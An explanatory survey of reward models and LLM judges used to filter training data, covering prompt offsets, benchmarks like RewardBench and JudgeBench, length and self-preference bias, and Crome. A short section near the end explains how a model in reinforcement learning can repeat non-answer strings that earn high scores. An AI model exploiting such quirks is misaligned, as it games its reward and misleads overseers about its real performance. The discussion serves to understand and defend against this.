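$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

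Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, r the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The probability is 0.88 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher and 0.12 if it scores 2 points lower.

The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores are equal and 2.13 when the preferred response trails by 2. Training raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. This factor is 0.12 when the preferred response leads by 2 and 0.88 when it trails by 2, so comparisons that the model gets wrong change it the most.

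### Ratings and written critiques

Some developers train on absolute ratings instead. A person gives each response a rating h, such as 3 out of 4 for helpfulness, and training minimises the squared error (r(x, y) − h)². *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two approaches on HelpSteer2, a dataset with both ratings and preferences for the same responses. Models trained on ratings did much better, although earlier work had found little difference at around 70 billion parameters. The two training sets differed slightly, because the preference version leaves out responses that annotators couldn't tell apart.

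Generative reward models write a critique of the response before scoring it. They resemble LLM judges but are trained specifically to score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that training one from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct failed, and that training succeeded only when it started from a model that already reasoned before answering.

### Choosing among responses to one prompt

Developers use reward scores to choose training data in two ways. One is rejection sampling, where they compare responses to the same prompt. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the steps. The current model writes several responses to a prompt, with enough randomness to make them differ. A reward model ranks them, and the software keeps the best one or few. The current model then trains on the prompt and the kept responses.

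Scorers other than reward models can do the ranking. *Aryabhata* (2025), the training report for a model built for India's JEE engineering entrance exam, describes sampling four worked solutions to each maths question and keeping only those with the right final answer. All four solutions were wrong for 31,470 questions, which the developers set aside for reinforcement learning. They began fine-tuning with the questions the model had solved all four times and gradually introduced harder ones.

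For the many tasks without an answer key, *RubricHub* (2026) has several models respond to each prompt and scores each response by the total weight of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the maximum possible score. The best response enters the training set if its score clears a threshold. This threshold has a clear meaning because each score is a share of the available points, whereas a reward model's scores have no fixed zero or maximum.

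The second use is filtering, where the software ranks a whole pool and keeps the top share. Many instruction datasets, including Alpaca, have only one response per instruction, so filtering them means comparing responses to different instructions. In the invented pool, only the worked pair and its copy share an instruction.

### The prompt offset

Bradley-Terry training never compares responses to different prompts. Take a trained reward model r and add to its scores any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt. In every training comparison the addition cancels:

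$$\big[r(x, y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

Adding a constant c(x), the prompt offset, to a reward model's scores for all responses to a prompt x leaves the loss unchanged, so the training data cannot be used to choose between the original model and the altered one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, concludes that a reward model is not "an absolute measurement device".

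Suppose a pool has two responses to each of two prompts, P and Q, and the budget is two pairs.

| Response | Original score | Score after adding 6 to Q |
|---|---|---|
| P, first | **3** | 3 |
| P, second | **1** | 1 |
| Q, first | −1 | **5** |
| Q, second | −2 | **4** |

Bold marks the selected pairs. Both sets of scores favor the first response to each prompt, with the same probabilities (0.88 for P and 0.73 for Q), so rejection sampling would choose the same responses from either column. But the filter selects both responses to P in one column and both responses to Q in the other.

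OpenDataArena's *Model-based Scorers*, the documentation for a set of data-scoring tools, tells users of one reward model that relative ranking means more than absolute values. That is good advice, but it doesn't solve this problem when each prompt has only one response, because the ranking itself then depends on the offsets.

One way to determine the offset is to train on ratings, because adding a constant to a prompt's scores would move them away from the ratings. Another is to collect comparisons between responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that these comparisons improved reward models significantly, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar.

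*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds a third choice, "neither", to each comparison and fixes its score at zero. A positive score then means that a response is acceptable. With scores of 3 and 1, the chance that the labeller picks "neither" is about 4%. Subtracting 5 from both scores raises it to 87%, so shifting both scores by the same amount now affects the loss. The experiment used simulated labellers and film reviews, so it doesn't show how well this works with people and ordinary instructions.

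*Helping or Herding?* (2023) instead adds a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, in order to combine several reward models whose offsets would otherwise be incompatible. This could harm filtering because it pulls the average score for every prompt towards zero, even if one prompt has two excellent responses and another has two bad ones.

### The Poolwise protocol

How much do offsets matter in practice? Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured this by judging reward models on the sets they select. Their protocol needs a pool of responses to many prompts, a score for each response, and an independent measure of its quality, such as a human rating. The software keeps the K highest-scoring responses in the whole pool and computes

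$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in S} u_i$$

where S is the selected set and uᵢ is the quality of response i. Random selection would on average give the mean quality of the pool. The protocol separately reports within-prompt accuracy, which is how often the model puts two responses to the same prompt in the right order. To estimate the uncertainty, the software resamples the prompts many times and repeats the selection each time.

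The main experiments use HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and keep 30% of the responses.

### Three ways to train on a prompt's average rating

To find out whether information about whole prompts improves selection, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the rating loss in two. Let eⱼ be the difference between the score and the rating of response j, among n responses to one prompt. Then

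$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + (\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2$$

where a bar marks an average over the prompt's responses. The first term on the right measures errors in the gaps between responses, and the second measures the error in the prompt's average score. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and scores of 1 and −1, the first term is zero because the gap is right. The second is 9 because both scores are 3 points too low.

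They trained models under three conditions. With correct targets, the loss has both terms. With permuted targets, each prompt's average score has to match the average rating of some other prompt. With omitted targets, the loss lacks the second term, which leaves the offset free, as in Bradley-Terry training. The permuted condition tests whether any gain comes from having the right averages rather than just from having a second term in the loss.

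The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each condition had five training runs per model size, on 5,239 prompts with four responses each. The table shows the averages on 1,123 new prompts.

| Model size | Average-rating target | Helpfulness of selected set | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% |
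| 1.7 billion | Omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Permuted | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

On a scale from 0 to 4, random selection gives 2.850 and sorting by the human ratings gives 3.808. Correct targets score higher than omitted ones by 0.118 points for the larger model and 0.095 for the smaller, and higher than permuted ones by 0.111 and 0.122. The advantage appeared in all five matched runs. Using correct targets instead of omitting them increases the gain over random selection by about a quarter to a third.

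At both sizes, the models with omitted targets were best at ranking responses to the same prompt, but they selected worse sets than the models with correct targets. Popular benchmarks such as RewardBench measure only how well a model ranks responses to the same prompt, so a developer who used one to choose between these models would pick the worse one for filtering.

A second experiment trained models, including a standard Bradley-Terry model, on 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and tested them on 378 HelpSteer prompts. When picking the best of four responses to a prompt, the model with correct targets led the 1.7-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model by 0.016 points, well within the noise. When filtering the whole pool, it led by 0.180 points.

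The free offset probably explains only part of that gap, because the model with omitted targets also has one and trailed the model with correct targets by just 0.060. The rating-based models also learned from the size of the difference between two responses, but this can't fully explain the gap either, because a Bradley-Terry variant that used this information did only slightly better than the standard one.

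### Subtracting each prompt's average

If offsets are arbitrary, removing them should help. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on six published reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the 378 HelpSteer prompts, two small language models wrote twelve reference responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged the scores of these responses and subtracted the average from the score of every candidate response to that prompt. They call this reference centering.

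In the earlier example, suppose the reference responses have an average score of 3.5 for P and −2 for Q. The centered scores are then −0.5 and −2.5 for P, and 1 and 0 for Q, so the filter keeps Q's responses instead of P's. A centered score measures how a response compares with the average reference response to the same prompt, so a bad response can still score high if the references are worse.

It made the selected set worse for all six models. The table shows the average helpfulness of the 454 responses selected from a pool of 1,512. Random selection would give an average of 2.83.

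| Reward model | Trained on | Raw scores | Change from centering | Responses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Preferences | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Preferences | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | Preferences | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

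Centering removed about three quarters of the first model's gain over random selection, because it selected fewer pairs from prompts with good responses and more from prompts with bad ones. Depending on the model, it selected 29 to 102 fewer pairs from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses.

The loss occurred at every budget from 10% to 70% of the pool. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse responses after centering, by 0.10 and 0.22 points. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, the share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, centering led five of the six models to select summaries with less key content and made almost no difference for the sixth, ArmoRM.

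### Why raw scores work across prompts

Surprisingly, the models trained on preferences had useful offsets to begin with, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not require scores to be comparable across prompts.

This is likely because a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. To rank responses to thousands of prompts, it has to learn features that matter in general, such as whether the response answers the question. If all four responses to a prompt have those features, all four will tend to score highly. The loss permits adding an arbitrary offset to the scores for each prompt, but training a single network on many prompts doesn't usually produce such offsets.

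The human ratings support this. Across the HelpSteer prompts, the six models' average scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. Part of that correlation comes from using the same responses for both averages. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the scores from one half of each prompt's responses and the ratings from the other half, the correlation fell to 0.22 to 0.31. The human ratings of the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.38, so the models captured a good part of the differences between prompts that were consistent across the halves.

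They then replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction and scored the responses again. The correlation on the full set of responses fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the useful information seems to come from how well a response fits its prompt, not just from how polished it looks by itself.

Raw scores still vary too much between prompts. On HelpSteer2, average human ratings differ between prompts hardly more than they would by chance, yet differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Some of this variation is clearly unwanted, since reward models gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, although people rated those responses about as highly as the others.

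Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated how much improving the offsets could help. Keeping each model's ranking within every prompt but taking the ideal number of responses from each prompt would raise the helpfulness of the selected set by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting the rankings within prompts as well would add only 0.04 to 0.06. These figures overstate what is achievable because they treat one person's rating of each response as the truth, but they suggest that nearly all the possible improvement would come from comparing prompts better.

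Finding better offsets is difficult, however. Several formulas combining a response's raw score with the reference average brought no clear improvement on new prompts. WildReward-8B, which was trained to give comparable scores across prompts, selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, about the same as the others.

These results concern answer merit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a preliminary test of training value. They selected 30% of a pool by raw scores and 30% by centered scores, and the two sets shared less than half their responses. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set, using preference training instead of ordinary fine-tuning. LLM judges found no difference between the two trained models. But neither beat the original model more than 51% of the time, so the training may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

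### MoDS

In *MoDS*, Du, Zong and Zhang (2023) introduced an early method for filtering instruction data with a reward model. They scored every pair with a small public model from the OpenAssistant project and kept those that scored above a threshold of 0 for Alpaca and 1 for a mixture of datasets with about 214,500 pairs.

The published examples include a sensible definition of economics, which scored 6.44. A response claiming that 2³ + 3² is 11 (it is 17) scored −3.09. In a third pair, the instruction was to assign a task to a design team, and the response only confirmed that this had been done. It scored −0.006, just below the threshold for Alpaca.

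A threshold chosen on one dataset is hard to reuse on another. In the experiments with *Poolwise*, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2, for five of the six models.

The threshold is the first of three steps in MoDS. The second picks a varied seed set by repeatedly adding the instruction whose embedding is farthest from those already chosen. In the third, a model trained on the seed set answers all the instructions that passed the threshold, and the reward model scores its answers. If an answer scores below a second threshold, MoDS treats the instruction as one that the model still needs to learn. It picks a varied subset of these instructions and adds their original pairs to the seed set, then trains a fresh copy of the base model on the combined set.

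The third step partly avoids the offset problem. For the large mixture, the second threshold is −1, so a pair qualifies only if the dataset's response scores above 1 and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores below −1, a gap of more than 2 points. The offset is the same for both scores, so it cancels in the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap means at least an 88% chance that the dataset's response is better. The comparison comes closer to measuring training value than the first threshold does, because it depends on what the model can already do.

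Du and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on 1,000 pairs chosen from Alpaca and compared it with one trained on all 52,002. GPT-4 rated the model trained on the selected pairs better on 589 of 1,030 test instructions, tied on 255 and worse on 186. A model trained on 4,000 pairs selected from the larger mixture also beat one trained on the full mixture.

The experiments provide little evidence about the reward threshold, because no model was trained on pairs drawn at random from the unfiltered pool. The random baseline used only pairs that had already passed the threshold, so it tested only the diversity step, which helped. The third step also helped in another comparison.

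### Selene Mini

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) includes the comparison that MoDS lacks. Selene Mini is an 8-billion-parameter model that Atla trained on data from 16 public datasets to evaluate other models' responses. The developers suspected that four of the largest datasets were uneven in quality, so they scored the pairs in those four with ArmoRM and removed any below a threshold.

To test the filter, the developers trained models on equal numbers of examples, for instance 20,000 chosen by reward score and 20,000 chosen at random from the same dataset. They measured how well these models evaluated responses in held-out data. Filtering was highly effective for some datasets and made less difference for others. The developers used these test runs to choose a threshold for each dataset and to decide whether to include it.

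This is a sensible way to use a reward model, though it requires extra training runs. The results may not carry over directly to an ordinary assistant, because Selene Mini learned to write critiques and verdicts. It also learned to avoid bad critiques, not just imitate good ones.

### CrowdSelect

A single score cannot distinguish an easy prompt with a good response from a hard one with an equally good response. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, try to get more information by scoring many models' responses to each instruction. They used a public dataset with 100,000 instructions, each answered by 19 language models and scored by three reward models. From the scores for one instruction, they calculate three measures:

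- Difficulty is the average score with its sign reversed, so an instruction counts as difficult if most models score badly on it.
- Separability is the variance of the scores.
- Stability is the rank correlation between a model's size and its score, averaged over several model families. It is high when larger models give better responses.

A prompt offset changes difficulty but not separability or stability, which depend only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. A low average score may also mean the instruction is broken. Two of the five instructions ranked most difficult are equations with no solution.

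CrowdSelect puts the three measures on a common scale and adds them up, giving stability double weight. It groups the instructions into ten clusters by embedding similarity and takes equal numbers of the top-scoring instructions from each cluster, 1,000 in all. For each selected instruction, the response with the highest reward score becomes the training response.

Li and colleagues trained four 3-billion-parameter models on these pairs. DeepSeek-V3 graded the models' answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, and on Arena-Hard it compared them with the Llama base model's answers.

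| Model | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, CrowdSelect | Arena-Hard, random | Arena-Hard, CrowdSelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 4.41 | 5.13 | 75.3 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B instruct | 6.36 | 7.10 | 74.8 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 6.50 | 6.63 | 72.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 6.79 | 7.13 | 78.2 | 85.2 |

CrowdSelect won every comparison, but it used the best of the 19 responses to each instruction, while the random baseline used one drawn at random. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama base model on CrowdSelect's instructions with randomly chosen responses, it scored 4.61 on MT-Bench. About 0.5 of the total 0.72-point gain therefore came from choosing the best response to each instruction, which is rejection sampling. The researchers also chose the weights for the three measures by comparing results on the same two benchmarks, so the table probably overstates the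 method's benefit.

Selecting pairs by plain reward score worked well in the same project. The Llama instruct model scored 6.20 on MT-Bench before training and 6.33 after LoRA training on random pairs. LoRA training on the pairs with the highest reward scores gave 6.51 to 6.94, depending on the reward model, and training on those with the lowest gave 3.79 to 4.04. The reward models were thus much better at identifying pairs that harm the model than at finding pairs that improve it more than random ones do.

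## How accurate and how biased judges and reward models are

Choosing pairs by score assumes that better responses get higher scores. To test this, researchers collect responses whose relative quality they know and count how often a judge or reward model ranks the best one first.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and the reward model earns a point if it scores the better one higher, so random guessing earns 50% on average. Some pairs contain working code and buggy code, and others contain a refusal and dangerous instructions. The Chat Hard part includes worse responses that are polished but answer a slightly different question.

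ArmoRM, which Atla used as a filter, was the best open model in the original tests, scoring 89.0 overall, 96.9 on ordinary chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard. Earlier researchers had tested reward models on leftover preference data, where labellers disagreed so often that accuracy could not rise much above 60% or 70%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Most prompts have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing on them is right 25% of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. Part of that drop comes from the format. If a model picks the right response over each wrong one 90% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it ranks the right response above all three only 73% of the time (0.9³).

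The table shows the top reward model in 2025, which has 8 billion parameters, and the best general-purpose model used as a judge.

| Part | What the top response must do | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Avoid factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | Obey an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | Reach the right answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
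| Safety | Refuse or comply as appropriate | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Answer the question asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | Be any one of several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| **Average** | | **84.1** | **79.5** |

The Ties part uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gaps among the right ones, so a model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" loses marks.

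The answer key is more reliable in some parts than in others. Software checks the exact constraints, and Malik and colleagues checked every maths item by hand. For factuality, they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Any error that both models missed would still be in the key.

Reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 tend to be better at picking the best of several responses to one prompt, as in rejection sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to each question from seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of the responses they chose. Like the original RewardBench, RewardBench 2 doesn't test for prompt offsets, the part of a score that depends only on the prompt.

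Benchmark accuracy is much less closely linked to training results, and above a modest level, extra accuracy made no visible difference to them. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn high rewards. The nine that suited the training setup scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, yet the models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on other tests. The best of these models was trained with the reward model that had the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine.

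### Agreeing with people and being right

Many tests of judges use human preferences as the answer key. This works when people can easily tell which response is better. But someone comparing two long proofs may lack the time or knowledge to check them, and may pick the worse one because it is longer or sounds more confident. A judge that makes the same mistake then gets credit for a correct answer.

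*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on answers that are objectively right or wrong. GPT-4o answered difficult questions several times each, and the benchmark kept the questions it got right only some of the time. This gave 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

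Each judge saw every pair in both orders and earned a point only if it chose the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt. Tan and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, which is a little harsh, because a judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would be right in both orders only 25% of the time.

The same rule complicates the comparison with reward models, which scored 59% to 64%. A reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect its result, and guessing would earn it 50%. Still, a reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B scored 62%, while the original Llama model scored 41% as a judge. The scoring rule alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

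Judging answers was about as hard as solving the problems. With a better prompt, GPT-4o picked the right answer in 56.6% of pairs, and it solved 54.6% of the same problems itself. In maths it judged 75% of pairs correctly and solved 59% of the problems, while in coding it judged 60% correctly and solved 74%. A developer filtering a coding dataset therefore can't assume that a model that writes good code will also recognise it.

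The better prompt told the judge to write its own answer first and use it as a reference. This raised GPT-4o's score on maths from 66% to 75% but slightly lowered its score on coding. The judge's own answer helps only to the extent that the judge can solve the problem.

Judges have improved a lot since then. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. The table compares judges' agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench to their accuracy on JudgeBench.

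| Judge | Agrees with people (MT-Bench) | Picks the right answer (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% |

These accuracy figures are based on one verdict per pair, which is probably why GPT-4o scores higher here than in the original experiment. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

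Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B agree with people almost equally often, but Gemini makes about a tenth as many mistakes on questions with a right answer. A developer who compared them only on human preferences would see no reason to pay for Gemini. Ranked by chance-corrected agreement, Llama is fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which uses questions with a right answer.

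For data selection, the lowest accuracies in the table matter as much as the highest, because scoring hundreds of thousands of pairs with a frontier model is expensive. Developers often use a small model like GPT-4o-mini instead, as Pang and colleagues did for DS2. The JudgeBench pairs are deliberately difficult, and a small judge will do better on the blatant errors in an ordinary pool. But on hard maths or code, its score is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

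### Correcting agreement for chance

Norman and colleagues argue that percentages like those in the MT-Bench column are misleading because two raters sometimes agree by luck. They prefer Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is how often the two raters agree and p_e is how often they would agree by luck alone. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini's 84.9% agreement on MT-Bench came with a kappa of only 0.51. For all 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 points below the raw percentage.

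Chance agreement explains only part of the gap. MT-Bench has three possible labels (the first response wins, the second wins, or a tie), and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third. At that level, a raw agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.51 would require chance agreement of 69%. The rest of the gap probably arises because the raw percentage leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, the low kappas mostly reflect how rarely judges and people agree about which responses are equally good. This matters less for data selection, because choosing either of two equally good responses does no harm.

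Repeating a judgment is a poor check on accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistakes each time. When Norman and colleagues reran Qwen 3 8B on the same comparisons, its verdicts were almost perfectly stable (reliability 0.992), but it had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges and was right on fewer than two thirds of the JudgeBench pairs.

### Different people want different answers

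Even an error-free answer key marks one response as best for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adapt when the user's wishes change. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, then four versions of the prompt, each calling for a different one of the responses. One task was to define "armed robbery". If the prompt asks for a precise legal definition, the reward model should score the terse, formal response highest, but if it mentions a safety workshop for teenagers, the chatty response should score highest. Each prompt also had two paraphrases.

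The reward model Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest accuracy on pairs of responses, 70.0%. It ranked the right response first among all four 49.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model that ranked all four responses at once, did best on that measure, with 49.3%. Guessing would give 50% on pairs and 25% among four.

The reward model and Qwen3-235B differed far more in stability. The reward model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt in 58% of cases, compared with only 16% for Qwen3-235B. The phrasings differed slightly in wording but had the same meaning.

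Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so the test may be easier or harder than real requests. Still, the results suggest that filtering can cause a problem that accuracy benchmarks don't measure. If a reward model tends to score one style highest and only partly adjusts for the request, keeping the top-scoring pairs will make the training set more uniform in style. A model trained on that set may then fail to fit its style to the user, for example by giving a teenager a legal definition.

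### Length and formatting

Length bias is a tendency to score longer responses higher than their content justifies. The cleanest way to measure it would be to lengthen a response without adding anything useful and see whether its score rises.

Norman and colleagues used a quicker method, calculating the correlation between the difference in length of two responses and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that length bias has become much less of a concern, at least when judges compare two responses using their prompt.

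This result is hard to interpret. Longer responses often contain more useful information, so even an unbiased judge should prefer them somewhat, and a correlation near zero could hide a bias towards shorter ones. Almost all the judges also had correlations below 0.01, although with the 2,391 comparisons in MT-Bench, chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 in either direction. This suggests that something in the calculation may be cancelling the effect. The study also didn't test judges that rate one response at a time, which is how most data filters work.

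Length control is the usual remedy when judges compare trained models. In its simplest form, a developer fits the judge's verdicts with

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(a + b \, \Delta L)$$

where ΔL is the difference in length, b is the effect of length and a is everything else. The developer then sets ΔL to zero. Suppose a is 0.4 and length contributes another 0.45. The judge prefers A 70% of the time, but the corrected figure is 60%. The AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark uses a more elaborate version of this correction. It can overcorrect, because a response that is longer for a good reason loses credit along with one that is merely padded. It also does nothing about headings, bullet points or a confident tone, unless the developer adds a term for each.

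Reward models learn these preferences during training. If the preferred responses in the training data tend to be longer or to have more bullet points, a model can lower its loss by rewarding length and bullet points. The Bradley-Terry loss does not distinguish features that make a response good from features that merely accompany good responses.

Rewording the inputs gives some idea of how much reward models depend on such features. The reWordBench test changes inputs from RewardBench in ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model in the standard way to compare responses. It scored 80.6% on RewardBench and 60.0% after the changes. There were 23 kinds of change, so the drop doesn't measure formatting bias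 alone.

### Training on causal rubrics

Srivastava and colleagues try to fix this by adding artificial comparisons to the reward model's training data. Their method, Crome, doesn't need a list of the misleading features. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a question and lists what makes an answer to it good, such as accuracy or relevance. This list is the causal rubric.
2. The language model rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse on one item of the rubric. Each rewrite and its original form a new comparison with a known winner.
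3. The software takes pairs of answers, including the rewrites, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any good, so it labels them a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new comparisons, and the software keeps those it gets wrong or finds difficult.

Making an answer clearer or more complete often makes it longer too, so a reward model trained only on the rewrites might learn to reward length. The third step teaches the model not to reward length by itself. It pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question, for which the longer answer is no better, and labels them a tie.

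For the ties, the loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\frac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The published formula has an extra minus sign in front of this term, which would push the scores apart.)

The table shows RewardBench accuracy for ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, for an earlier method of robust training called RRM, and for Crome.

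| Starting model | Standard | RRM | Crome | Crome on Chat Hard, compared with RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | +4.3 |

Crome had the best average each time, mainly because of large gains on safety. But it did worse than RRM with both larger models on Chat Hard, where a polished answer to the wrong question is paired with a plainer answer to the right one. Chat Hard is the part of RewardBench closest to the problem Crome is meant to solve. Crome did better on the reworded inputs. In one experiment, the accuracy of models that compare pairs of responses was 60.0% with standard training, 64.7% with RRM and 67.9% with Crome.

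Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 32 responses to the same prompt. With 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and the standard model's in 22%, with ties in the rest. This is encouraging for rejection sampling, though GPT-4 may have its own biases.

Crome depends on the language model that writes the rubric. If that model includes impressive structure as part of quality, the reward model will learn to treat it as a cause of quality. No robust training entirely removes sensitivity to rewording. Even with Crome, accuracy was about 17 points lower on the changed inputs than on the originals.

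### Short strings that win high scores

Some judges and reward models give high scores to very short strings that don't answer anything. A researcher can identify such a string by submitting it as the response to many unrelated instructions. One high score could be a coincidence, but high scores on most of the instructions mean the string itself causes them.

These strings are a serious problem in reinforcement learning, because a model that happens to produce one can get high rewards by repeating it. They are less common in data selection, since nobody writing ordinary responses is looking for them. They become a risk when outsiders contribute data and know which model will score it, or when the responses come from a model trained against the same scorer.

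Crome's ties would only partly help, because they teach a reward model to give two irrelevant answers the same score, and the loss is equally low whether both scores are high or low. A developer can add comparisons in which an empty answer loses to a real one or, before scoring begins, remove responses too short to answer their instruction. A minimum length has to vary with the instruction, though, or it will remove good answers such as "Canberra". Neither measure protects against strings that nobody has discovered yet.

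### Preference for a model's own output

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. This is difficult to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. The experiment has to separate the preference from the quality of the answers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures how much models favour their own answers by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Several models answered medical questions, then ranked all the answers. For each answer, the study compares the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the others. If the other models rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is one place. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than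 the other models did, even when its answers rarely came first. The effect remained after adjusting for position and for how generous each judge was.

Removing the rubric did not weaken the judges' bias towards their own answers, so the bias doesn't come from a rubric that happens to suit their style. Hiding the models' names didn't help either, so the judges seem to favour a style of writing whether or not the answers are labelled as their own. They favoured their own answers slightly less when the names were shown, but the difference was only about 8% of the bias.

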